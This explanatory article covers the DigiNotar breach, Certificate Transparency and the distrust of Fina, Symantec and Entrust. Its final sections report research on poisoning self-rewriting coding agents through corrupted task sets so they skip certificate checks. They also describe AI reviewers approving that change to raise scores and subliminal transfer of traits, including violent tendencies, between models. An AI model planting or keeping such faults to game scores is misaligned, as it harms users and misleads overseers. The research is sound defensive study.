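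The encryption worked, but the connection ended at the attacker's machine, which could read everything she sent. The machine could pass her messages on to Google over a second encrypted connection and return Google's replies, so Gmail would look normal to her. This is called a man-in-the-middle attack. The machine could also show her a copy of the login page and collect her password. Hoogstraaten and colleagues think either may have happened.

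The damage could continue after the connection ended. Prins points out that the attacker could copy her login cookie, a small piece of data that shows a website she has already logged in, and use it to open her mailbox and read her stored mail. Once he could receive her mail, he could also reset her Facebook or Twitter password and take over those accounts.

Fox-IT inferred the forged directory answers from the pattern of the traffic. The number of victims repeatedly rose and then suddenly fell, as it would if planted answers expired. Some victims' traffic also went through encrypted relays abroad, so equipment at an Iranian provider could not easily have intercepted it. This is good evidence, though Hoogstraaten and colleagues say they could not be certain without detailed knowledge of Iran's network.

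DigiNotar's status server provided the best measure of the attack's size. Between 30 July and 29 August, it returned 654,313 "good" responses about this certificate to 298,140 different internet addresses. About 95% of the requests came from Iran, and a sample of the other addresses consisted mainly of relays. The number of people affected is less certain because several people can share an address, one person can use several, and some old browsers never checked a certificate's status.

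The server gave all these answers although DigiNotar had no record of the certificate, because under the standard of the time it returned "good" for any certificate that DigiNotar had not revoked. On 1 September, on Fox-IT's advice, DigiNotar changed the server to report every certificate missing from the company's records as revoked. Comparing the requests with those records a month earlier would have revealed a large number of requests about an unknown certificate.

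### Why nobody could complete the list

Fox-IT counted 531 false certificates, but the true number may be higher. Investigators identified them by picking out names in the signing servers' logs that looked wrong for a Dutch certificate authority, such as Skype, Facebook, the CIA and Mossad. A false certificate in the name of a small Dutch company would not have stood out.

The investigators had copies of only 333 of the certificates, including the one from the Gmail user's warning. For the other 198, the logs contained a name but no serial number, which DigiNotar needed to revoke a certificate.

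The logs were unreliable because DigiNotar kept them on servers that the intruder controlled. On the server for government and legal-signature certificates, logging stopped for about eight hours on 2 July. Hoogstraaten and colleagues describe how the intruder could have copied the database and logs, issued several certificates and then restored the old copies, leaving no trace. Investigators could therefore treat suspicious entries as a sign of tampering, but could not rule it out if they found none.

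DigiNotar's records were so badly damaged that its staff could not find the Google certificate in their own software, even after the public warning. Its serial number survived only in a deleted file that Fox-IT later recovered. To revoke the certificate, DigiNotar had to create another with the same serial number and revoke that.

Fox-IT also found 236 serial numbers that it could not match to any certificate. Of these, 203 were on the server that had issued the 198 missing certificates, and most of the 203 probably belong to those certificates. The other 33 were on three servers whose logs showed no false certificates. They may have come from software errors, abandoned requests or further false certificates. Hoogstraaten and colleagues therefore call the total number of false certificates "unverifiable".

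This doubt mostly did not apply to the certificate authority that served card payments. According to DigiNotar, that authority's smartcard had been in a vault throughout the break-in, so its key could not have signed anything. A paper record of when staff inserted and removed the other smartcards might have ruled out misuse of more keys, but DigiNotar had none.

### The warning in Chrome

Besides making the usual checks, Google's Chrome browser compared certificates for Google's sites with information about Google's keys built into the browser, a technique called key pinning. The false certificate failed this comparison even though DigiNotar's signature on it was valid, so Chrome blocked the page and showed a warning.

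On 28 August a customer of an Iranian internet provider posted the details on a Google help forum, and others soon reported the same thing. Germany's government computer security team alerted its Dutch counterpart, which contacted DigiNotar the next day. DigiNotar revoked the certificate that evening.

By then the interception had gone on for more than three weeks, and other Chrome users had presumably seen the warning and given up or ignored it. People often ignore certificate warnings. ENISA cites a New Zealand bank that accidentally let its certificate expire, and all but one of 300 users dismissed the warning.

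Pinning worked because Chrome's information about Google did not come from DigiNotar or any other authority. Google could arrange this easily because it made both the browser and the websites. But users of other browsers got no warning, and pins for Google did not protect the other sites on the intruder's list. The status server also received small numbers of requests about other unknown certificates, so smaller attacks may have gone unnoticed.

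ENISA suggested a more general version, in which a website tells the browser on the first visit which authority it uses. This would protect someone who had used the site before an attack began, but not someone whose first visit the attacker intercepted.

### What PwC had certified

DigiNotar had passed yearly audits. On 1 November 2010, the accountancy firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (2010) certified that DigiNotar's "management system for issuance of certificates" complied with two European technical standards. The certification was valid for three years, subject to yearly surveillance audits. It covered the registration of customers and the generation, distribution and revocation of certificates. It also covered "extended validation" certificates, which require additional identity checks, and 98 of the 531 false certificates came from DigiNotar's authority for extended validation.

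A Dutch court later explained that PwC's certificate created a legal presumption that its holder met the requirements for issuing legal-signature certificates (Rechtbank Rotterdam, 2013). The national telecoms regulator supervised legal-signature certificates, but not the ordinary website certificates that the intruder used against Google's customers.

When the regulator, OPTA, ended DigiNotar's registration, the company's bankruptcy trustee objected that the auditors had never criticised the shared login system or the lack of central logging. OPTA rejected this argument in its ruling on the objection, *Beslissing op bezwaar beeindiging registratie Diginotar* (2012), replying that an auditor's silence does not show that a security measure is adequate. It also held that DigiNotar had broken a standard in PwC's certificate that required limits on access and a separation of roles.

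Schultze (2011), in *DigiNotar EV and Auditor Accountability*, asked on a Mozilla mailing list whether the maker of Firefox would still accept PwC's audits. The answer was "TBD". Another participant, Jean-Marc Desperrier, listed three possible explanations: the audit's criteria were too weak to catch such faults, DigiNotar had misled PwC, or PwC had done a poor job. OPTA's reading of the standard counts against the first explanation, at least for the shared login. The published documents do not show which of the other two is right. DigiNotar may also have changed its network after the audit. In an earlier PwC report, de Bruijn (2008) had warned of such changes and written that errors or fraud might go undetected.

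Outsiders could not investigate much further because they had only PwC's one-page certificate, not the audit itself. Schultze wondered whether Mozilla should have required authorities to publish more. In the same discussion, Lucas Adamski proposed that Mozilla stop accepting an auditor's work for six months after an intruder compromised one of that auditor's clients, for a year after a second case, and permanently after a third. This would give auditors a reason to look harder, but it would sometimes punish auditors who had been careful.

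*Weakest Link in the Chain*, a report by the digital rights group Access Now, argues that a simple security audit would quickly have revealed DigiNotar's weaknesses. That is plausible, since the security firm DigiNotar consulted on 25 July took only two days to identify a known flaw that the intruder had used to get in. However, Prins notes that the same firm did DigiNotar's regular penetration tests (simulated attacks), so the company did have outside testing.

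PwC withdrew its certificate on 21 September, more than three weeks after the breach became public. According to Rechtbank Rotterdam, PwC cited DigiNotar's bankruptcy as the reason.

### Forty days without disclosure

DigiNotar discovered the false certificates on 19 July, and the public learned of them 40 days later from someone outside the company. By then DigiNotar had received the security firm's report confirming the break-in. On 28 July it found that someone in Iran had been checking the status of a false certificate for Yahoo. At the end of July its staff still believed they had contained the incident. According to BTW Media, Mozilla later criticised DigiNotar for not telling it about the incident. DigiNotar did not formally report the break-in to the police until 5 September.

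The large-scale interception began 16 days after the discovery. If DigiNotar had warned the browser makers at once, they could have removed the company from their root stores before then, as most of them did within a week of the forum post. Users who installed the update would have seen a warning instead of an apparently secure Gmail page.

ENISA notes that European law at the time required only telecommunications companies to report security breaches. DigiNotar also had a strong motive to stay silent, because a certificate authority can sell very little once browsers reject its certificates.

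### Removal and bankruptcy

Blocking the known false certificates would not have been enough, since nobody knew how many others there were. The intruder might also have copied genuine certificates, keeping their serial numbers and dates but changing the key, so a certificate dated before the break-in was no safer. The browser makers therefore had to stop trusting DigiNotar altogether. Its legitimate certificates stopped working too, as Kaplan and Lendl pointed out in *Zwischenbericht DigiNotar Certificate Authority Hack und Relevanz für Österreich* (2011).

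The Dutch government had a harder decision about its own DigiNotar certificates. They traced back to the state's root certificate, so removing DigiNotar's root would not have disabled them. DigiD, the system citizens use to log in to public services, and the national vehicle registry relied on these certificates. Notaries and bailiffs also needed DigiNotar's signature certificates to register deeds with the land registry. Fox-IT had no proof that the intruder had issued false government certificates, but it had found traces of the intruder on the server that issued the government's certificates.

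According to *DigiNotar* (2013), a journal article, the interior minister held an emergency press conference in the middle of the night on 2 September. The government took operational control of the company, stopped using its certificates and switched to other certificate authorities. RAD's *De zaak 'DigiNotar'*, a government audit report, found that officials had seen a considerable risk of social disruption. The affair occupied the national crisis organisation for two weeks, according to the Dutch justice inspectorate, Inspectie Veiligheid en Justitie.

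Some customers needed longer than others to replace their certificates. The notaries and bailiffs went to court to keep theirs until they had replacements, but lost on 27 September, a week after the bankruptcy. DigiNotar's administrators revoked the government and signature certificates the next day, and most of the rest on 1 November. The tax administration kept using its own DigiNotar certificates even after that, with additional precautions.

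### Any authority could vouch for any site

Browsers accepted any listed authority's signature for any site, so they accepted DigiNotar's for Google, even though Google had never asked the company for a certificate. Few of the victims in Iran had probably heard of DigiNotar. ENISA observed that because browsers treated all listed authorities alike, websites had little incentive to choose a more secure one.

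Every additional authority on the list increased the danger. Suppose, for illustration, that each authority has a one in 1,000 chance of a serious breach in a given year, and that breaches are independent. With ten authorities, the chance of at least one breach is about 1%. With 600, roughly the number in browsers at the time, it is about 45%.

Browsers listed hundreds of authorities but required a signature from only one, so each additional authority gave attackers another target. Additional checkers make an attack harder in Wheeler's test, or when a user requires several rebuilders to agree, because the attacker then has to corrupt all of them.

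Stricter supervision could make breaches less likely but would not remove this weakness. SCL's *The DigiNotar Case*, a legal commentary, doubted that a proposed European regulation would fix the problem. The proposal mainly extended to website certificates the kind of rules that already covered signature certificates, and DigiNotar had held a valid audit certificate under those existing rules.

Public logs later made false certificates easier to find, but in 2011 the main remedy was to stop trusting the authority that issued them. This is harder when the authority is large. Comodo, a much bigger company than DigiNotar, had suffered a similar attack in March 2011, which also produced false certificates. Prins reports that the intruder left the same Persian phrase in both break-ins, supposedly meaning "I will sacrifice my soul for my leader".

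Someone calling himself ComodoHacker also published a calculator program signed with the false Google certificate, so he must have had its private key or help from someone who did. Phrases can be copied and keys shared, so this does not prove that one person was behind both attacks, but it makes a connection likely.

Removing DigiNotar caused a crisis in one small country. Comodo had about a quarter of the world market for website certificates, and ENISA thought authorities of that size were arguably "too large to fail".

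## Certificate Transparency and the removal of failed authorities

In 2011 website owners had no general way to find out which certificates authorities had issued in their names. Google had key pinning in Chrome, but few other companies could arrange the same. Certificate Transparency, a system of public certificate logs, now lets any owner check. The logs are append-only, so an operator can add entries but cannot change or delete old ones without leaving evidence. The DigiNotar breach prompted the system, according to *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), the internet company Cloudflare's account of a more recent incident.

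### How a certificate gets into a log

*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, specifies how authorities, logs and browsers work together. When a bank orders a new certificate, for example, the authority sends a draft to a log. The log checks that the draft's signatures lead back to an authority it accepts, which keeps out junk, and returns a signed timestamp, which is the log operator's promise to include the certificate. The authority copies the timestamp into the finished certificate and sends that to the bank. It has to submit a draft because the finished certificate contains the timestamp and so can't exist until the log replies.

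When a customer opens the bank's website, her browser also checks for the timestamps. Cloudflare says that many browsers reject a certificate unless it comes with timestamps from at least two logs. An intruder who controls an authority must therefore either publish his false certificate where the website's owner may see it, or keep it out of the logs and have those browsers reject it.

The browser accepts the log operator's signed timestamp, which is a promise to log the certificate, because waiting for proof that the certificate is in the log would delay the connection. Anyone who has seen the timestamp can demand that proof later. If the operator can't supply it, the signed timestamp shows that the operator broke the promise.

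Somebody still has to check the logs. A monitor is a program that regularly fetches all new entries and searches them for particular names. The bank can run its own monitor or use somebody else's. If the monitor finds a certificate the bank never ordered, the bank can ask the authority to revoke it or ask browser makers to remove the authority. The specification by Laurie and colleagues does not prescribe a response.

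Logging exposes a false certificate only after an authority has issued it, and an attacker can use the certificate until somebody notices and browsers stop accepting it. Even so, logging might have made a large difference in 2011. The large-scale interception began about two weeks after the last known false DigiNotar certificates appeared, so Google would have had at least that long to find the one in its name. Fox-IT's investigators would also have had a list, stored on servers the intruder did not control, of the certificates that browsers could accept.

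### Merkle trees and inclusion proofs

A log could prove that it contains a certificate by sending a complete copy of itself, but a large log would take far too long to download. Logs instead use a Merkle tree, a structure that combines the hashes of all the entries, pair by pair, into a single hash called the root. The specification gives one formula for the leaves, which are the hashes of individual certificates, and another for the nodes above them:

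leaf = HASH(0x00 || certificate)

node = HASH(0x01 || left || right)

The sign || means the items are joined end to end, and "left" and "right" are the two hashes directly below the node. The single bytes 0x00 and 0x01 distinguish the two kinds of hash, so nobody can pass off a node as a certificate. The log's operator signs the root, which would change if any certificate or the order of the certificates changed.

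Take a log with eight certificates, d0 to d7. Call their leaf hashes h0 to h7, and write h01 for the node above h0 and h1, h0123 for the node above the first four leaves, and so on. A user has certificate d3 and the signed root, and wants to check that d3 is in the log. The log sends her three hashes: h2, h01 and h4567. She then computes:

h3 = HASH(0x00 || d3)

h23 = HASH(0x01 || h2 || h3)

h0123 = HASH(0x01 || h01 || h23)

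root = HASH(0x01 || h0123 || h4567)

If her result equals the signed root, d3 is in the log. This is called an inclusion proof, and it doesn't require her to see the other seven certificates. An operator who had left d3 out would have to find three hashes that still led to the signed root, which is infeasible with a secure hash procedure.

Doubling the number of certificates adds one level to the tree and so one hash to the proof. The example had eight certificates, or 2³, so its proof needed three hashes. A billion is slightly less than 2³⁰, so a proof for a log of a billion certificates takes about 30 hashes. Each SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes, which makes the proof about 960 bytes, while the leaf hashes alone would total 32 gigabytes.

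### Checking that nobody has rewritten the log

A log operator might later want to delete an embarrassing certificate. A consistency proof shows that the current log still begins with all the entries from an earlier version, in the same order.

Suppose a monitor saved the root, h0123, when the log had four certificates, and the log now has eight. The log sends h4567, and the monitor checks that HASH(0x01 || h0123 || h4567) equals the new root. If the operator had altered d1 in the meantime, the left half of the new tree would no longer match the saved root, and the check would fail.

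The calculation takes more hashes when the old log does not fill exactly half of the new one. If the monitor had saved its root when the log held only three certificates, the log would have to send h2, h3, h01 and h4567. The monitor would rebuild the old root from h01 and h2, and the new root from all four. Even for a billion certificates, the specification's upper limit is 31 hashes.

### A log that shows people different contents

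Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that these proofs do not stop a dishonest operator from keeping two versions of a log and showing them to different people. In the Iranian case, such an operator could have shown the victims a version containing the false Google certificate and shown Google's monitor a version without it. Each version would be a valid Merkle tree, and all its inclusion and consistency proofs would succeed.

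Comparing signed roots can expose a log operator who shows different versions of the log to different users. As an invented example, suppose Google's monitor has a signed root beginning 4b2e for a log at one million entries, and a user in Tehran has one beginning 91c0 for the same log at the same size. A log can have only one root at a given size, so the two signatures together prove that the operator cheated. But someone has to obtain both roots to compare them. The Certificate Transparency specification leaves the methods for doing this to other work and says that, without them, users have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

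Certificate Transparency therefore adds another party that users must trust, though they are still much better protected than in 2011. If a browser requires timestamps from two logs, an attacker can deceive it only by controlling a certificate authority and either having the cooperation of both logs' operators or stealing their keys. The attacker must also keep the victims from ever comparing the logs' roots with anyone outside their group.

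### Fina's certificates for 1.1.1.1

A false certificate can also appear in a properly run log without its target noticing. Cloudflare runs a public name server at the address 1.1.1.1, which millions of devices use to look up the addresses of websites. Devices can make these lookups over an encrypted connection, and the server must then present a certificate for 1.1.1.1 itself, because a device can't look up a name before it has reached the name server. Someone who had a false certificate for 1.1.1.1 and could intercept the traffic could read people's lookups and send back forged answers.

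Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued 12 certificates for 1.1.1.1 without Cloudflare's permission. Fina revoked five of them within 33 minutes of issue. The other seven stayed valid for between about nine days and more than three months. All 12 were in public logs.

The first public report of the certificates in Cloudflare's timeline is a post on the discussion site Hacker News on 1 September 2025, more than 18 months after the first certificate was issued. Cloudflare received two private reports over the next two days, and its staff misjudged both. The company began investigating on 3 September, after a message on a public mailing list. CyberInsider's *Cloudflare’s 1.1.1.1 DNS privacy risked by unauthorized certificates* credits that day's report to the researcher Youfu Zhang. Microsoft blocked the certificates the same evening, and Fina revoked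 the last three the next morning.

Cloudflare was unusually well placed to notice, because it operates some of the logs and runs a monitor that warns its customers about unexpected certificates. But the monitor did not send alerts about certificates for numerical addresses. Cloudflare also had too many names and certificates for its staff to review by hand, and it had not built good enough filters. Because the alerts were so noisy, it had not switched them on for all its domains. A small company with one website and a monitor set up would have had a far easier job.

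Once people checked the logs, they were very useful: Cloudflare had a first list of nine certificates 15 minutes after declaring an incident, whereas Fox-IT never completed its list for DigiNotar. However, the logs could show only the certificates that Fina had submitted. Most software for encrypted lookups, unlike browsers, doesn't require certificates to be logged, so Fina could have issued working certificates for 1.1.1.1 that never appeared in a log. Cloudflare calls the detection "a lucky one" for this reason.

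Fina said the certificates were internal tests in which someone had entered the wrong address. Perincic, in *Financijska agencija (Fina): Mis-issued certificates*, the authority's public incident report, puts the total at 13, because Fina had also issued one for 2.2.2.2, an Oracle address. Outsiders had to point out that certificate, and they also found others with private network addresses and malformed names, which Fina had left out of its report. Fina's rules had allowed test certificates since 2019, and its internal audits had concentrated on certificates that customers ordered. The report gives the source of the disclosure as "Self Reported", although Fina had learned of the problem from Cloudflare and Microsoft.

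Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone used the certificates in an attack. It could not rule out an attack, because it can't see interception close to the user and could not verify Fina's statement that the private keys had been destroyed. Chrome, Firefox, Android and Apple's systems did not accept Fina by default, which limited the number of people at risk.

Windows trusted the Fina certificate authority, so Fina's mistakes exposed every Windows user whose software relied on Microsoft's list of trusted authorities. The security blog Unmitigated Risk counted about 201 unexpired Fina certificates, fewer than one in five million of all those issued, and argued that this fell well short of Microsoft's own requirement that authorities provide "broad value" to its customers. Microsoft has long been generous in admitting authorities. *Security Economics in the HTTPS Value Chain*, by Asghari,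 van Eeten and colleagues, found 116 organisations on Microsoft's list in about 2013, compared with 61 on Mozilla's.

### The removal of Symantec

A log's operator can't punish an authority for what the log reveals, but the makers of browsers and operating systems can drop the authority from their root stores, as they did with DigiNotar. Symantec, an American security company, was much harder to drop because it had issued more than 30% of all valid website certificates as of January 2015.

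Google led the decision and published its reasons. Markham (2017), in *Final Decision by Google on Symantec*, passed them on to the mailing list where Mozilla was deciding what Firefox should do. By Google's account, Symantec first reported 127 certificates that it had not properly checked, and the number grew with each round of questions to at least 30,000. Symantec had let at least four other organisations issue certificates through its systems, had not supervised them properly, and had not promptly disclosed what it knew about their failings. Google based its case on this record of poor supervision and did not allege that anyone had used the certificates in an attack. It also said that outsiders could easily have identified the problems from public information and what Symantec had shared.

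| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 19 January 2017 | A public message on a Mozilla list questions some of Symantec's certificates |
| 23 March 2017 | Google proposes a gradual removal |
| 27 July 2017 | Google announces its final dates |
| 1 December 2017 | Deadline for new certificates from Symantec's old systems |
| About 17 April 2018 | Chrome stops accepting Symantec certificates issued before June 2016 |
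| About 23 October 2018 | Chrome stops accepting nearly all the rest from the old systems |

The April step depended on Certificate Transparency. After an incident in 2015, Symantec had to log every certificate it issued from 1 June 2016. Outsiders could inspect those certificates, so Google was willing to accept them for another six months. Google had no comparable way to check the older ones.

The process took 21 months from the first public message because removing Symantec at once would have hurt many people who had done nothing wrong. Every affected website needed a new certificate. Some websites had to keep working with old devices that recognised only the longest-established authorities, several of which Symantec had bought. Visitors to websites that had not switched in time would have seen so many warnings that they might have learned to ignore them. Google also observed that when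 only one browser rejects an authority, people tend to blame the browser.

Mozilla's telemetry showed that Symantec's certificates accounted for 42% of the checks Firefox made. Google thought this greatly overstated the likely disruption, because busy websites weighed heavily in the figure and many of them replaced their certificates automatically. Markham had proposed rejecting the older certificates from 1 December 2017. Google considered October, December and January but still ruled them out, because website operators would have had too little notice or been in the middle of their usual end-of-year freeze on changes.

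The delay left users relying for longer on certificates that Google no longer considered trustworthy. The delay was probably reasonable because, unlike in the DigiNotar case, nobody had found an attack in progress. Google reserved the right to move faster if new risks emerged.

According to Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017), Symantec decided to sell its certificate business to another authority, DigiCert. Symantec did not rebuild its systems.

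### The removal of Entrust

In June 2024 Google announced that Chrome would stop accepting new certificates from Entrust, one of the oldest authorities. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) cites six years of compliance failures, unmet commitments to improve, and no measurable progress after publicly disclosed incidents. Hours before the announcement, Ristić's *Entrust in Trouble* (2024) described Entrust's persistent problems with Mozilla and other root stores since 2020.

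Red Sift's *Google will no longer trust Entrust certificates from October 2024* reports that Entrust's chief executive, Todd Wilkinson, told customers that the events behind the decision had "no security implications". He may have been right that nobody had been harmed, but Google's policy requires an authority to bring Chrome's users benefits that exceed the risk of keeping it. An authority that repeatedly breaks its promises over small faults gives browser makers little reason to believe it will report a serious one, and DigiNotar's silence in 2011 is a good argument for acting before a serious fault goes unreported. The policy leaves a great deal to Google's judgement, and the companies Google can ruin have no vote in its decisions.

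Entrust's removal was less disruptive than Symantec's because no website had to replace a certificate early. Chrome continued to accept Entrust's existing certificates until they expired and rejected only certificates with log timestamps after 11 November 2024. Apple and Mozilla chose cutoff dates later that month, according to DigiCert, a competitor that was offering to take on Entrust's customers.

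Certificate Transparency also made it safer to set a deadline after which an authority's new certificates would not be trusted. An authority writes the issue date in its own certificates, so a dishonest one could avoid the deadline by entering an earlier date. The log's operator supplies a separate timestamp, which Entrust could not have backdated without the operator's help.

After its removal, Entrust could no longer sign certificates for the main browsers itself, but it did not have to give up its customers. As Cloudflare explained to its own customers, Entrust arranged for another authority, SSL.com, to help it provide certificates that browsers would accept.

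### What the buyers of certificates pay for

Browser makers have to impose these penalties because an authority's customers, the owners of websites, have little reason to. Website owners can't see how well an authority protects its signing keys. Asghari and colleagues add that even an owner who could see this would gain little by choosing carefully, since a breach at any other authority would still put their website at risk. An authority's spending on security mostly protects other authorities' customers, whom it can't easily charge.

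Asghari and colleagues did not find the race to the bottom that one would expect in the certificate market. Certificates of the same type do the same job, so buyers should choose the cheapest, and authorities should cut their spending on security to lower their prices. The researchers tested this using about 1.5 million valid certificates collected from public websites in 2010 and the prices advertised in early 2013.

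| Type of certificate | Lowest price | Average price | Highest price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirms control of the domain only | $0 | $81 | $249 |
| Also confirms the organisation | $38 | $258 | $1,172 |
| Extended validation | $100 | $622 | $1,520 |

Symantec, GoDaddy and Comodo together had more than three quarters of the certificate market. Expensive brands sold very well even though buyers had cheaper options. GoDaddy charged about a tenth of the market leaders' price for extended validation certificates but had only around 5% of that market.

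Large companies were paying certificate authorities for help managing thousands of certificates across many countries, and for a well-known name that would protect them from blame if something went wrong, rather than for the security of the authority's systems. Some authorities advertised a "warranty" for website visitors who lost money because of a wrongly issued certificate, but the researchers knew of no case in which one had paid out.

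Another sensible reason to buy from the market leaders was that browser makers would hesitate to remove them. DigiNotar's customers had to replace tens of thousands of certificates in about a week. A customer of Symantec or Comodo could expect more time, even after a similar breach. Large authorities therefore had less reason to fear removal than small ones, which partly explains why they could charge more.

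The study's prices and market shares come from different years, and some of its findings about large customers are based on a few conversations. The researchers did not measure the authorities' security, so they could not show whether the expensive ones were better or worse protected. They did show that price and market share were poor guides to security, since several of the leading authorities had suffered breaches.

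Public logs now let anyone find certificates with malformed names or with addresses that the customer doesn't own. But the logs contain only certificates, so a weak password like DigiNotar's would not be detectable from them until somebody had exploited it. The people who study the logs most closely are mainly browser makers and volunteers, not certificate buyers.

Asghari and colleagues expected browser makers to be extremely reluctant to remove a market-leading certificate authority. Browser makers were reluctant, but by late 2018 Chrome had stopped trusting certificates from the old systems of Symantec, the largest authority. Customers who had paid extra for Symantec's name had to replace their certificates, as DigiNotar's customers had, but they had months to do it.

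## Faults that pass from one AI version to the next

Thompson's backdoor passed from each infected compiler to the new compilers it built. AI developers also use older models to make newer ones. Coding agents write code for their successors, and companies train new models on text from existing models. Researchers have tested whether faults can pass to new models by either route.

*Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (Roesner and Kohno, 2026) studies coding agents that rewrite themselves. The tested agents are research projects, but the paper notes that Anthropic's Claude Code already writes much of the code for its own later versions, with people reviewing it.

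### Three agents that rewrite themselves

Each agent in the study combines an AI model with a surrounding program, which includes tools and written instructions for the model. The model never changes. The agent attempts a set of programming tasks and receives a score. It then reviews the record of its attempts, and proposes and makes a change to its tools or instructions. The new version attempts the tasks again, and the cycle repeats.

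In these experiments, the Darwin Gödel Machine wrote new tools for itself, while the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) and Hyperagents edited their own instructions. Roesner and Kohno imagined an attacker who could not tamper with the agent or its model but could supply the tasks, for instance by publishing a corrupted task set that an unsuspecting developer then used.

The corrupted tasks were meant to plant a fault in how programs handle certificates. A program that connects to a secure website should check the site's certificate, as a browser does, but the tasks rewarded agents for writing programs that skip this check. An attacker who can intercept such a program's connections does not need to break into a certificate authority, because the program will accept a certificate he made himself.

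As a control, Roesner and Kohno developed agents on clean versions of the same tasks. They then gave each finished agent ten neutral tasks, three times each. The neutral tasks involved ordinary public websites and gave the agent no reason to skip the check.

| System | Model | Tasks used in development | Runs | Faulty solutions in each run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine (altered) | Qwen3.5-397B | Corrupted | 2 | 30 of 30 |
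| Darwin Gödel Machine (altered) | gpt-oss-120b | Corrupted | 2 | 0 of 30 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine (altered) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Corrupted | 2 | 0 of 30 |
| SICA | Qwen3.5-397B | Corrupted | 2 | 30 of 30 |
| SICA | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Corrupted | 1 | 30 of 30 |
| Hyperagents | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Corrupted | 2 | 30 of 30 |
| All three systems | One or two models each | Clean | 8 | 0 of 30 |

The clean runs are good evidence that the corrupted tasks caused the fault. The infected agents also skipped the check when the web connection was a small part of a larger job, such as looking up a city's coordinates. In those tests, the infected agents produced 10 to 15 faulty solutions out of every 15, and the original agents produced none.

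The 30 solutions in a run all come from one agent, so they show how consistently that agent misbehaves once it has the fault. They are much weaker evidence of how often development on corrupted tasks would produce such an agent, because Roesner and Kohno ran each combination only once or twice.

### Where the fault did not take hold

Roesner and Kohno could not infect the published version of the Darwin Gödel Machine. Its instructions call for general improvements rather than ones that suit only particular tasks, and in early trials it never wrote the kind of tool the attack needed. The researchers rewrote those instructions, which their imagined attacker could not have done. They think the original wording protected the agent by accident, because its makers meant it to keep the agent from fitting itself too closely to its tests.

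Even with the altered instructions, two of the three models resisted. In one run, gpt-oss-120b wrote a tool that skipped the check by default, but it never used the tool. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote one tool that tried to solve the certificate problem safely and another that skipped the check only on request.

The same model, Sonnet 4.5, produced only faulty solutions in SICA and Hyperagents, so a buyer can't judge an agent's resistance by which model it uses. Sonnet 4.5 dates from late 2025, and later models may do better, but they will also run inside programs that reward high scores.

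Most of the other faults the researchers tried failed in early trials. A hidden backdoor that responded to a keyword was among the more promising, but it appeared in the solutions of only one run (12 of 30). A fault that made programs accept signed data without checking the signature did better, appearing in 43, 15 and 35 of 48 solutions on the three systems. The attack seems to work best with faults that resemble bad habits programmers already have, such as switching off a security check to get something running.

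### Three AI reviewers approved the change

SICA guards against bad changes by having three AI reviewers, each with different instructions, examine every modification before the agent adopts it. In the Qwen runs, all three endorsed making the agent skip certificate checks in a "universal and unconditional" way. Their objections were about complexity and testing, and none was about security.

In the Sonnet run, the part of SICA that proposes changes called the instruction a "security anti-pattern" and suggested skipping the check only where necessary. The reviewers asked only for simpler wording, and the final version still contained the instruction to skip the check unconditionally.

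The attacker had chosen the case the reviewers would get wrong, although nobody had tampered with the reviewers themselves. Three reviewers gave little more protection than one, because all three treated a higher score on the corrupted tasks as an improvement.

Roesner and Kohno then added a reviewer with instructions to veto anything insecure. In the first round, the reviewer approved the change, reasoning that the insecure code was only for a test environment and that the agent would otherwise fail its tests. About half of the agent's solutions to neutral tasks were then faulty. In the next round, the reviewer objected, and all the solutions were safe. This was only one short trial, but it suggests that a security reviewer can help and that the program should enforce the reviewer's veto whatever the effect on the score.

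### Further development on clean tasks

The researchers took one infected agent from each system and developed it further on four different sets of tasks. The table gives the number of faulty solutions, out of 30, afterward.

| Tasks used in further development | Darwin Gödel Machine (altered) | SICA | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The corrupted tasks | 29 | 30 | 29 |
| Clean versions of the same tasks | 28 | 30 | 30 |
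| A general set of security tasks | 27 | 30 | 30 |
| Tasks that penalise this particular fault | 8 | 0 | 0 |

Clean tasks made almost no difference. A program that skips the check still works with an honest website, so the fault never lowered the agent's score. The researchers had added a task about certificates to the security tasks, but its wording did not mention secure connections. The agents often solved it without using their faulty tool or instruction, so they had little reason to remove either.

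Only tasks aimed at this fault had much effect, and only Hyperagents deleted the bad instruction. SICA kept a milder version, and the Darwin Gödel Machine wrote a safe tool but left the faulty one beside it. A developer who didn't know what to look for would probably not have written those tasks. But the agents started out clean and their models never changed, so a developer who suspected trouble could go back to the original agent.

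A bad instruction can persist across versions of these agents much as Thompson's backdoor did, but for a simpler reason. His compiler had to reinsert the backdoor at each rebuild, whereas these agents make each new version by editing the old one, so the instruction stays until something removes it. Inheritance is also a matter of chance, because it depends on what the model proposes and whether it later follows its own instruction.

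The bad instructions were in plain English and the tools were in ordinary code, so a programmer who read them could find the fault. Standard security scanners should find it too. But the wording can still be deceptive. In SICA, Sonnet instructed the agent to allow for skipping the check "when needed". A reviewer might reasonably have let that pass, yet the agent skipped the check in all 30 solutions.

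### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described what they called subliminal learning, in which a "student" model trained on the output of a "teacher" model picks up one of the teacher's traits, even though the output seems unrelated to that trait. *Nature* published a version of their study in April 2026. Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* reports that violent tendencies and a liking for owls passed between models in this way.

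In the standard experiment, the researchers tell the teacher that it loves an animal and then ask it to continue lists of numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything but numbers. The student starts as a copy of the teacher's base model, the trained model from which later versions are made. It trains on the lists without seeing the instruction about the animal. The researchers then ask the student to name its favourite animal.

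*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) reports a repetition of this experiment with a teacher that favored cats. The base model chose cats in 3.1% of its answers. After training on the teacher's numbers, the student chose them in 91.1%. A control student trained on numbers from an ordinary teacher chose them in 2.9%, so number lists in general do not produce this preference.

### Why a shared base model matters

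According to *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026), Cloud and colleagues also showed theoretically that, under suitable conditions, training a student on a teacher's output moves the student toward the teacher if both started with the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

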